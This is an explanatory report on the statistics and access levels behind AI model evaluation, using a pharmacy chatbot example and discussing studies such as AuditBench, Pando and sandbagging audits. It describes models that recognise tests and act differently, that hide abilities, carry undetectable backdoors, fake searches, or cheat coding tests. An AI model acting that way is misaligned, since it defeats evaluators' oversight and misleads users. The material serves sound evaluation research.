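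NIST tried statistical mixed models on the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. The scores were similar to plain averages, but the intervals for generalised accuracy were narrower. The method also showed differences between benchmarks with similar average scores. A set of models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin questions, the models were more consistent from one try to the next, but some questions were much harder than others. On the fallacies, more of the variation came from different answers to the same question. Repeating the test would therefore improve the precision of the fallacies score more than that of the penguin score, which needs more questions.

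### When a mixed model misleads

The narrower intervals come from extra assumptions. One is the bell curve, which fits badly if half the questions are trivial and the other half nearly impossible. Another is that, once the equation has accounted for ability and difficulty, a right answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to the next. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains why this assumption can fail even for a language model that starts each question afresh. For example, two dosage questions might both require converting milligrams to micrograms, and a model that can't do this will fail both. If the equation has no term for that skill, it treats the second failure as independent evidence, which makes the interval too narrow.

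A single number for ability may also be too simple, because an AI model's performance can depend on both the benchmark and the scaffold. Hardy and colleagues included terms for both in the mixed model they fitted to 29,923 agent results. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, cites earlier work in which item response models, which are similar to mixed models and come from educational testing, did not work well on language models. When answers vary a lot between tries, a few results can't show whether a question is bad or the model got it wrong by chance.

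A test score also depends on how the evaluator chooses to analyse the results. Luettgau and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. Pooling all the questions gives an average of about 78%, while their mixed model gives the two subjects equal weight and estimates overall performance at about two thirds. Two subjects are also too few to show how much performance varies across subjects, so the interval around the overall estimate depends heavily on the prior, the range of values the evaluator considered plausible beforehand. This dependence is a common complaint, and Luettgau and colleagues reply that a prior is at least written down, where others can criticise it. NIST adds that mixed models provide some ways of checking their assumptions.

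### Is the second chatbot better?

A rival chatbot takes the pharmacy's test and answers 415 questions correctly, or 83%. If the pharmacy knows only the two totals, it has to treat the scores as coming from independent samples. Their standard errors are 1.8 and 1.7 points, so the standard error of the gap is √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points. The 3-point gap is about 1.2 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96, so the pharmacy can't tell which chatbot is better.

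But both chatbots answered the same questions. The results for each question might look like this:

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First chatbot right** | 385 | 15 |
| **First chatbot wrong** | 30 | 70 |

The two chatbots did equally well on 455 questions, so only the other 45 help show which is better. Of those, the rival won 30 and lost 15. If the chatbots were equally good, each of the 45 would be like a coin toss, and the difference between wins and losses would have a standard error of √45, or 6.7. The actual difference of 15 is about 2.2 standard errors. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. By the usual standard the rival is better, although neither total has changed.

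Pairing won't always distinguish a gap of this size from chance, and 45 is a favourable number of questions for the chatbots to differ on. Wang derived a rule of thumb from comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models, which is that the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of one model's score. Here that is 1.8 points, which would mean that the chatbots differ on about 80 questions and that the gap is only 1.7 standard errors. Miller, using plausible but invented variances, calculated that a paired test needs about 969 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points.

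The leaflets matter here too, because the 2.2 is right only if the 45 differences are unrelated. If the rival's wins came mostly from a few leaflets, the evidence would be weaker. A correlation of only about 0.08 between the five differences from each leaflet would bring the 2.2 below 1.96. The pharmacy can check this if it has the result for each question and knows which leaflet each question belongs to.

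### Choosing the top of a long list

When many models are ranked, the one in first place has probably been lucky as well as good. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark with 500 tasks. Two of its 173 entries shared the lead with 79.2%. The researchers drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all the entries again. They did this 5,000 times, each time recording how far the winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on the full test. After scaling the result to 500 tasks, they estimated that the leading score was about 0.9 points too high.

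That correction is small, but new records on the benchmark often beat the old ones by less. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Each of the joint leaders came first in only about 30% of the draws, and Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a top group whose order the test can't determine. Their main analysis assumes that the tasks are independent, though the correction changed little when they tried other assumptions. They could not have done these analyses with total scores alone.

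### How often reports give the uncertainty

Most published benchmarks omit these calculations. In a 2025 survey by Bean and colleagues, 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, though practice may have improved since those papers were published. Reported standard errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluation set-ups produce standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. If so, an interval reported as 3.5 points either way should be about 6 to 9 points either way.

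Readers can seldom compare a score with another party's measurement. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) analyzed 101,955 reported results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

### Publishing the result for each question

For a paired comparison, the pharmacy needs only a file with 500 rows, each giving a question number and a mark for each chatbot. Another column could name the leaflet. The tester already has this information when the test ends, so publishing it takes little extra work, and it doesn't reveal the model's weights or training data. In the example, this information changes the conclusion from "too close to call" to "the rival is probably better".

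*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the questions, the answers and the test conditions too. The researchers built an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. One test in the archive, from a collection called bAbI, is supposed to measure basic deduction. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped 1,000 questions by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the animal in the answer. For example, all 240 questions whose answer was "sheep" fell into one group. The scores may partly reflect which animals a model tends to name, and nobody could have discovered that from the totals.

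Publishing everything risks contamination, since developers may deliberately or accidentally train later models on the questions. The paper suggests withholding some questions, giving access only to verified researchers, or releasing the data after a delay. Converting and checking the files also takes work, although nobody has to rerun the test. A tester worried about contamination can still publish the question numbers and marks without the questions, which is enough for the paired comparison.

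## What can an evaluator learn from a model's outputs alone?

The pharmacy used only black-box access to compare its two chatbots. It sent them questions and counted the correct answers. Cen and Alur argue that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. If a developer provided only the training data, the training code or a description of the model's design instead, an evaluator could not tell from these how the finished model behaves. Two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ in accuracy or fairness, because the result also depends on other choices and on the weights' starting values. Testing the trained model gives direct evidence of how that particular model behaves.

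There are also practical arguments for black-box testing. It reveals few trade secrets, and the auditor can try situations that haven't come up yet. A test is easy to repeat and works on any architecture, so nobody has to rewrite it when the developer changes the model's design. To find out whether a company's human recruiters discriminate, an auditor would have to gather them, hand out applications and hope that nobody behaves better than usual because of the audit. Cen and Alur write that black-box results for an AI system, by contrast, are certain to match how it would behave in practice.

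Evaluators can test models without knowing how they work inside, and routinely do so when they give one benchmark to models from several companies. It is harder to defend the claim that the results are certain, because evaluators don't always test the product that customers use, and recent models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Cen and Alur also accept that outputs can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and that a failed test may not show the developer what to fix. Even a perfect score on a realistic test supports only a limited conclusion, and the evaluator can calculate that limit.

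### What 10,000 safe answers prove

Suppose the pharmacy draws 10,000 questions at random from those its customers send, and the chatbot gives no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

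For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 10,000 trials, the bound is 0.03%. At that rate, a service handling a billion queries a day would fail 300,000 times a day. ChatGPT's users were sending even more, about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

The true rate could also be zero, because 3/*n* is only a ceiling. Doctors call this formula the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk. Drug-safety specialists apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, though *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes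 that it can make them look more common than they are. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If the pharmacy's marker misses half of all dangerous answers, for example, the ceiling doubles to 0.06%.

The ceiling also rises if the trials aren't independent. An evaluator who asks 100 questions 100 times each has 10,000 answers, but if failures depend mostly on the question, *n* is closer to 100 and the ceiling is closer to 3%. Similarly, if each of an agent's tasks takes 100 steps, 10,000 steps without a failure amount to only 100 tasks without a failure.

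When an evaluator checks for 20 kinds of failure, each with its own 95% bound, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be much higher than 5%. To be 95% confident in all 20 together, the evaluator can allow each bound a 0.25% chance of being wrong instead of 5%. Since ln(0.0025) is about −6, each bound rises to about 6/*n*.

Cen and Alur point out that New York's rules on hiring tools require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but don't specify what the auditor should presume. If the auditor presumes that a tool complies, a significant result can overturn that presumption but can never confirm it, so the employer has a reason to supply as little data as possible. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the employer has to provide evidence that it does. A regulator could, for example, presume that a chatbot's failure rate is above 0.03% and drop the presumption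 after 10,000 trials without a failure.

This soon becomes impractical for very rare failures, because bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes three million trials with no failures. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out, citing work from 1993, that software engineers ran into the same problem long before language models.

An evaluator who knows where failures are likely can learn more by testing there than by sampling questions at random. If one customer question in 1,000 is about blood thinners, a random sample of 10,000 will include about ten of them. The pharmacy could instead ask 3,000 questions about blood thinners alone, though this would not test answers about other medicines. Finding no dangerous answers would put the failure rate on blood thinner questions below 0.1%, which is at most one dangerous answer about blood thinners per million customer questions.

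*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a way to automate part of this work by searching for prompts that cause a rare, severe behaviour and estimating how often it would occur over a range of prompts the evaluator chooses. The researchers tried it on 12 models, looking for responses that use extreme amounts of computing resources. The method needs only black-box access, but its estimates depend on the chosen range of prompts.

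### When the test questions differ from real ones

The rule of three applies only to inputs like those in the test. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain almost no snow. A buyer in a snowy region will drive in snow on nearly every trip, and the clean test record can't be used to predict how the car will behave there.

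To see how large the error can be, suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice whenever a customer writes in Polish. Only one test question in 100,000 is in Polish, but one customer in ten writes in it. The chance that 10,000 test questions include no Polish is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. If none of them do, the chatbot gets the same test results as one that is always safe, even though it fails 10% of its customers.

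Srivastava proves a general limit for such cases. Let ε be the share of test inputs that set off the bad behaviour, δ the share in real use, *m* the number of tests, and *L* how much worse the model does on those inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the evaluator doesn't know what real users will send, then any method of estimating the real failure rate has a worst-case average error of at least

(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)^*m*.

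For the Polish example, with *L* = 1, this is 0.025 × 0.90, or about 2.3 percentage points. The rule of three seemed to put the rate below 0.03%.

If a model misbehaves only in Polish, a tester who thinks to try Polish may find the problem. But the bad behaviour might depend on something with no visible pattern, such as a secret code. Srivastava shows that if the triggering inputs are scattered at random, choosing questions cleverly doesn't raise the chance of hitting one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could build a model whose dangerous behaviour no evaluator could find in a practical amount of time without the key. These worst-case proofs show that a model could pass every black-box test and still be dangerous, but they don't show that any commercial model is like this.

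The obvious remedy for ordinary mismatches is to test on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had a new model write the next answer. Another model then checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several releases in the GPT-5 series.

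According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release 84% of the time, counting only cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, covered only some of the categories. In those categories, the older test predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

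Some forecasts were much worse. In what the researchers call calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the software in the simulation and in the real product. The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates did.

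Evaluators can't reliably detect rare failures this way. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a run of one million has about a 10% chance of including at least one case.

Outside evaluators don't have the developer's recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Using WildChat, they still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

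### Is it the system that customers use?

Evaluators usually send questions through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program query a model directly, but most people use a website or an app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether results carry over by sending identical questions both ways between March and May 2026. The study covered GPT 5.3 Instant, GPT 5.4 Thinking, three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes. Its nine benchmarks measured general ability, social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy, which here means siding with whoever tells the story. The researchers sent each question five times by each route, using a new chat every time and sending the two versions within seconds of each other.

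Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did worse overall on the website, but the gap varied widely between benchmarks. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% on the website. On BBQ, the social-bias benchmark, GPT 5.3 Instant did 2.5 points better on the website, enough to reverse the order of OpenAI's two models. A buyer choosing between them by bias score would therefore choose differently depending on whether they were tested through the API or the website.

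Results were also less repeatable on the website than through the API. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time on the website, compared with 96.9% through the API.

Wang and colleagues break the route from question to answer into nine layers, each of which can affect a score. They kept the input, the user's context and the tools the same on both routes, so those three can't explain the gap.

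| Layer | What may differ on the website | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The site may alter the text | Sent the same plain text |
| Account and routing | Subscription, hidden experiments | Kept subscriptions and settings the same; couldn't see hidden routing |
| User's context | Saved instructions, earlier chats | Turned personalisation off and started new chats |
| Company's instructions | A hidden system prompt | Added publicly circulated versions to the API queries |
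| Model settings | Temperature, amount of reasoning | Varied these through the API |
| Servers | Scheduling, stored results, separate machines | Sent both versions together; couldn't see the rest |
| Weights | Possibly another version of the model | Couldn't check |
| Tools | Automatic web search | Turned tools off, or told Gemini not to search |
| Output | Formatting, filters | Removed formatting; hidden filters may remain |

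The experiments with instructions and settings didn't explain the gap. Adding a system prompt made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the website's, but the average size of the accuracy gap, ignoring direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature had no significant effect, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in one of eight comparisons.

The companies may run different versions of a model on the website and in the API. Wang and colleagues call this the central limitation of their study, since they could only match each website model to the API model with the closest name. An outside evaluator has the same problem. If the company advertises the website and the evaluator tests the API, the evaluator can find a difference through black-box access without learning what caused it.

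Testing only the website is slow. The researchers sent at most 150 queries every three hours to stay within the companies' limits, and at that pace 10,000 trials would take more than eight days. A company's terms of use may also forbid automated queries to its website.

### Refusing, not trying and not being able

Even when evaluators know which system they are testing, a bad answer can be hard to interpret. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to find the security flaw in a program and gets a useless reply. The model may lack the skill, it may have stopped too early, or its training may have made it avoid such requests. An open refusal is easy to recognise, but a vague or deliberately weak answer can look exactly like one from a model that lacks the skill.

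The evaluator can reword the request, allow more tokens, or give the model a harmless task that needs the same skill. If performance improves, the model had more ability than its first answer showed. If not, it is more likely that the model lacks the ability, though another prompt might still have worked.

The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each type of conventional test as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". It labelled 5.1% of conversations from the deployment simulation as evaluations, about the same share as for real ones.

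This shows that the model can spot a test when asked, but not that it does so unprompted. The researchers therefore also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote while working. In tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend, it wrote that it was being evaluated for this in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the type of test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Such remarks also seemed to influence the model's decisions more often in these tests than in the simulation. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its clean record resembles the car's record without snow, because situations it doesn't recognise as tests are almost absent from testing but make up almost all of its use.

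### What the model writes before it answers

Many recent models write out their reasoning before giving an answer. The model generates this text, called a chain of thought, in the same way as the answer, so it counts as an output. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its full chain of thought, but OpenAI doesn't show the public the raw reasoning from its models. The reasoning can contain evidence that the answer lacks. If a model tells a customer that it has checked a medicine's label, but wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't open the label and would guess, an evaluator who reads the reasoning can see that the model deceived the customer.

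Williams and colleagues used a simulation based on public chats to measure how much it helps to read a model's reasoning. Forecasts of misbehaviour such as deception were off by an average factor of 2.5 when the grading model could read the reasoning, and 3.1 when it couldn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain. The researchers expect it to vary with the kind of misbehaviour.

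A model's reasoning text can omit factors that affected its answer, because the text isn't a record of the model's computation. For example, the pharmacy's chatbot might recommend a painkiller and write that it chose the cheapest, when the real cause was a brand name in its system prompt. An evaluator who can edit that prompt could remove the name and ask again. If the recommendation changes while the prices stay the same, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

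Williams and colleagues think models' reasoning generally reveals their intentions today, but warn that future models may write less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide what they intend. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, though a model's statement that it guessed still gives the evaluator something definite to investigate.

### The loss of token probabilities

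Token probabilities count as grey-box access, but some companies used to provide them to any customer with an API account. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists how their availability has changed. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could return probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step. GPT-5 returned none, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also returned 20, but Google had withdrawn the feature by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude models have never offered it. The list ends in March 2026, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

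One method that depends on these numbers is G-Eval, which uses a language model as a marker. Markers tend to give the same few whole-number scores to everything, which makes it hard to rank similar answers. G-Eval instead averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the marker gives a summary a 3 with probability 0.3, a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.1, the score is

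3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.1 = 3.8.

Without the probabilities, the evaluator sees only a 4.

When a model's output probabilities aren't available, an evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence instead. Hsiao asked models for their confidence from 0 to 100, after warning them about overconfidence and telling them to argue both sides first. On questions where human experts disagreed, the stated confidence of the more recent GPT models performed better than G-Eval, which needs output probabilities. The comparison covered only OpenAI's models because Anthropic's and Google's latest models didn't return those probabilities.

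A model's stated confidence can't always replace token probabilities. Miller's method for reducing the noise in a test score uses the actual probability of the correct answer. Evaluators also need token probabilities to calculate the chance of a known dangerous answer, which they do by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If an API returns only the five most likely tokens, this calculation fails whenever the answer's next token isn't among them. The evaluator then has to estimate the chance by sampling, which takes millions of conversations if the answer is very rare.

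## What does access to a model's internals add?

Token probabilities are only a small part of what a model's internals contain. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that outputs alone can't support a rigorous audit, and the access they called for went well beyond token probabilities. By then, developers had let some outside auditors test their newest models, but as far as the public knew, those auditors saw little beyond the outputs.

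They start from the fact that black-box tests can't rule out failures nobody thought to look for. When a test finds a failure, the developer can train the model on the bad examples, but if the developer doesn't know the cause, this may leave the underlying fault in place.

Casper and colleagues therefore think white-box access is worth having even if customers will only see the outputs. But their paper surveys earlier research, and some of its best evidence on gradients comes from image classifiers. Other researchers have since measured how much several of these methods add for language models.

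### Searching for failures with gradients

Suppose an evaluator is looking for a customer message that makes the chatbot recommend a double dose of paracetamol. Gradients replace much of the trial and error with a calculation. If the message enters the model as a list of numbers *x*, and *p* is the probability of the bad answer, then for a small change δ,

*p*(*x* + δ) ≈ *p*(*x*) + ∇*p*(*x*) · δ,

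where ∇*p* is the list of gradients, one for each number in *x*. A single calculation therefore estimates the effect of every possible small change. For an image, the evaluator can shift each pixel slightly in the most damaging direction. Text is harder, because nobody can move a tenth of the way from "tablet" to "capsule". One solution is to use the gradients to shortlist replacement words, then run the model to see which of them work.

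Casper and colleagues point out that much black-box searching is an indirect form of gradient search. Some programs estimate the gradients from many queries. Others find a failure in an open-weight model and try the same input on a closed one. Human testers and black-box programs can still compete with gradient search on language models, but they tend to find different failures. People write messages that make sense, while gradient search often produces gibberish that no person would think of.

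A successful search with gradients proves that the chatbot can fail, but not that customers will run into the failure. An unsuccessful one is better evidence of safety than an unsuccessful search that used the same effort without gradients, though it still leaves most inputs untried.

Evaluators can also alter a model's activations directly instead of changing the words of a message. Every message produces a pattern of activations, but direct changes can also produce patterns that no message would. A model that stays safe under these changes has therefore passed a harder test than a search through messages. If it fails, though, the failure may depend on a pattern that no customer could cause.

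### Changing the model to find out what it can do

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested whether evaluators learn more when they can modify a model. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and used eight published methods to make it "unlearn" biological knowledge that could help someone cause harm. They saved eight versions for each method and added one public model, making 65 in total. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 techniques, of which five changed only the input and six changed the model's activations or weights.

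The original model correctly answered 70% of multiple-choice questions on this knowledge. After the unlearning method that the researchers rated highest, it scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The best input technique raised the score to only 28%, so a black-box evaluator could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best technique that changed the model raised the score to 66%. The extra training probably hadn't just taught the model the answers, because the same kind of techniques raised the original model's score by only one point.

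Che and colleagues also tested whether evaluators could use fine-tuning to anticipate bad behavior on inputs that nobody has tried yet. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning tests recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five input techniques. The UK's AI Security Institute then supplied a private input test, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well in 60 of the 65. A model can behave at least as badly as its worst result under input tests, and fine-tuning gives an approximate upper limit. The researchers also tried to predict each model's worst result under input tests from its results on other tests. Including tests that changed the model raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83, which means the share of variation explained rose from about 59% to 69%.

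All 65 models came from one small model, and versions made with the same method are likely to be similar, which limits how far these results generalize. The researchers repeated the comparison on nine models, most of which other people had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat input techniques, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between the two methods' results.

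The maximum may also be higher than anything users of a closed model will see. If customers can't fine-tune the pharmacy's chatbot, they may never see an ability that appears only after fine-tuning. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so an evaluator who skips that step leaves out something real users can do.

Evaluators also worry about sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, some trained to underperform on certain tests, and a second team try to identify which ones those were. The second team classified one of the five models correctly using outputs and activations, and two once it could also train the models.

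Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need that proof. But the contest involved one team of testers and few models, and Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons.

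### Reading activations and changing them

Suppose a customer tells the chatbot that she is seven months pregnant. Four messages later she asks about back pain, and the chatbot recommends ibuprofen, which is unsafe late in pregnancy. It may have failed to retain the information about her pregnancy, or it may have retained it but failed to use it. The developer would fix these faults differently, but both produce the same answer.

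A probe is a simple classifier that an evaluator trains on a model's activations. Here the evaluator would record the activations from many conversations, label each one by whether the customer was pregnant, and find weights **w** and a constant *b* so that the score

**w** · **h** + *b*

is positive for the activations **h** of pregnant customers and negative for the others. If the probe works on new conversations, the chatbot's activations contain information about the pregnancy. But this doesn't show that the information affects the advice.

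Probes can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' political views. If no probe can predict from the activations whether a user claimed to be liberal or conservative, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to those views. This would be stronger evidence than a set of even-handed answers. But a probe may be too simple to find information that is there. A capable model may also represent a user's politics just to follow the conversation, so a successful probe wouldn't show whether the model panders. In the sandbagging contest, probes worked better than black-box methods but gave false alarms about harmless habits, such as frequent use of double negatives.

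A probe finds only what the evaluator trained it to find. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It approximates the activations as

**h** ≈ **b** + *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + *a*₃**d**₃ + …,

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and most of the *a*'s are zero. Another language model usually labels the features by looking at texts that activate them. For the question about back pain, the evaluator might see "painkillers" and "pregnancy" on the list without having asked about either. A label can be wrong, however, and an active feature may have no influence on the answer.

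Steering can test for influence. The evaluator subtracts the average activations for customers who aren't pregnant from the average for those who are. This gives a direction **v**, which the evaluator adds to the activations while the chatbot answers somebody else:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**,

where α sets the strength. If the chatbot now warns this customer against ibuprofen, the direction affects its advice. But the steered model isn't the one that customers use, and with a large α it may do things that the original never would.

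### Do these tools help an investigator?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares how well black-box and white-box tools help to find a model's hidden behaviour. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour in some versions by training on conversations that demonstrate it, and in others by training on made-up documents that describe it. Because the models often revealed their behaviour when asked, the researchers also trained them not to, using either good examples alone or both good and bad ones.

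The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the guesses correct. The researchers tried 13 combinations of tools and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each combination, or 896 runs per combination.

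With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box. One has the target continue plain text outside the chat format (58.0%), another has it write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third has it finish an answer whose opening words the investigator supplies (51.6%). These scores are for scaffolded versions, in which a second language model writes many different prompts and returns all the results. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chat, at 34.5% to 35.0%.

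The five white-box tools included a sparse autoencoder and two kinds of steering. The other two turn activations into words. The logit lens shows which tokens a model would predict if it stopped partway through its calculation, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. How well they worked depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Behaviour implanted with | Trained not to confess with | Average of the five white-box tools | Scaffolded text completion |
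|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples | 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat | 86.6% |
| Documents | Good and bad examples | 3.5 points below chat | 82.6% |
| Conversations | Good examples | About 34%, the same as chat | A modest gain over chat |
| Conversations | Good and bad examples | 3.8 points below chat | At most 2.1 points above chat |

One steering tool, which pushes the target towards honest answers, lowers these averages. It cut the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%. On the models in the first row it did 11 points worse than chat, so the other four white-box tools averaged about 51%. Excluding the worst tool after seeing the results biases this average upward, and it is still far below 86.6%.

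White-box tools made a large difference for some behaviours. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat, eight with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This clue led the agent to the answer in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another.

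### The tool-to-agent gap

Some tools produced good clues without improving the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It arose partly because the agent didn't use tools it had. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it.

Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, and the agent spent its time investigating them. The agent also had trouble forming hypotheses from clues. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests checked for. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for cheating.

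This also happened with black-box evidence. Summaries of test conversations described one model as growing more enthusiastic as a chat went on. This was the model's hidden behaviour, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

Access to activations isn't useful by itself. The raw output of the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle was too long and noisy for the agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues had to build several stages of filtering before the agent could use it. An outside evaluator with two weeks and no filtering software might learn more by prompting the model.

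### When asking the model works just as well

A white-box tool can also appear to help when a better question would have revealed the same thing. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false one. An AI investigator saw ten decisions by a model and had to predict its others. These are the average percentages it got right:

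| What the investigator had besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| The best gradient-based tool | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| A sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool when the explanations were true, but was worse than having only the ten decisions when they were false. The gradient-based tool helped in all three cases, by about four to six points. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and a method for tracing the model's internal circuits gave no reliable benefit.

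Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any white-box tool can add. Let *I* be the information that the tool's output provides about the model's next decision, given what the investigator already knows from the earlier decisions, the explanation and the new case. The tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √(*I*/2). If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, *I* is zero and the tool can't improve accuracy.

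Gradients did better because they measure how much each fact affects the decision. The logit lens results depended mostly on which fact was being examined, whether or not the rule used that fact. The pregnancy probe has the same weakness, since it can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. The gains from gradients are small, though, and each score has a margin of error of about two points. The hidden rules are also much simpler than most behaviour that worries evaluators.

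### Do implanted behaviours resemble natural ones?

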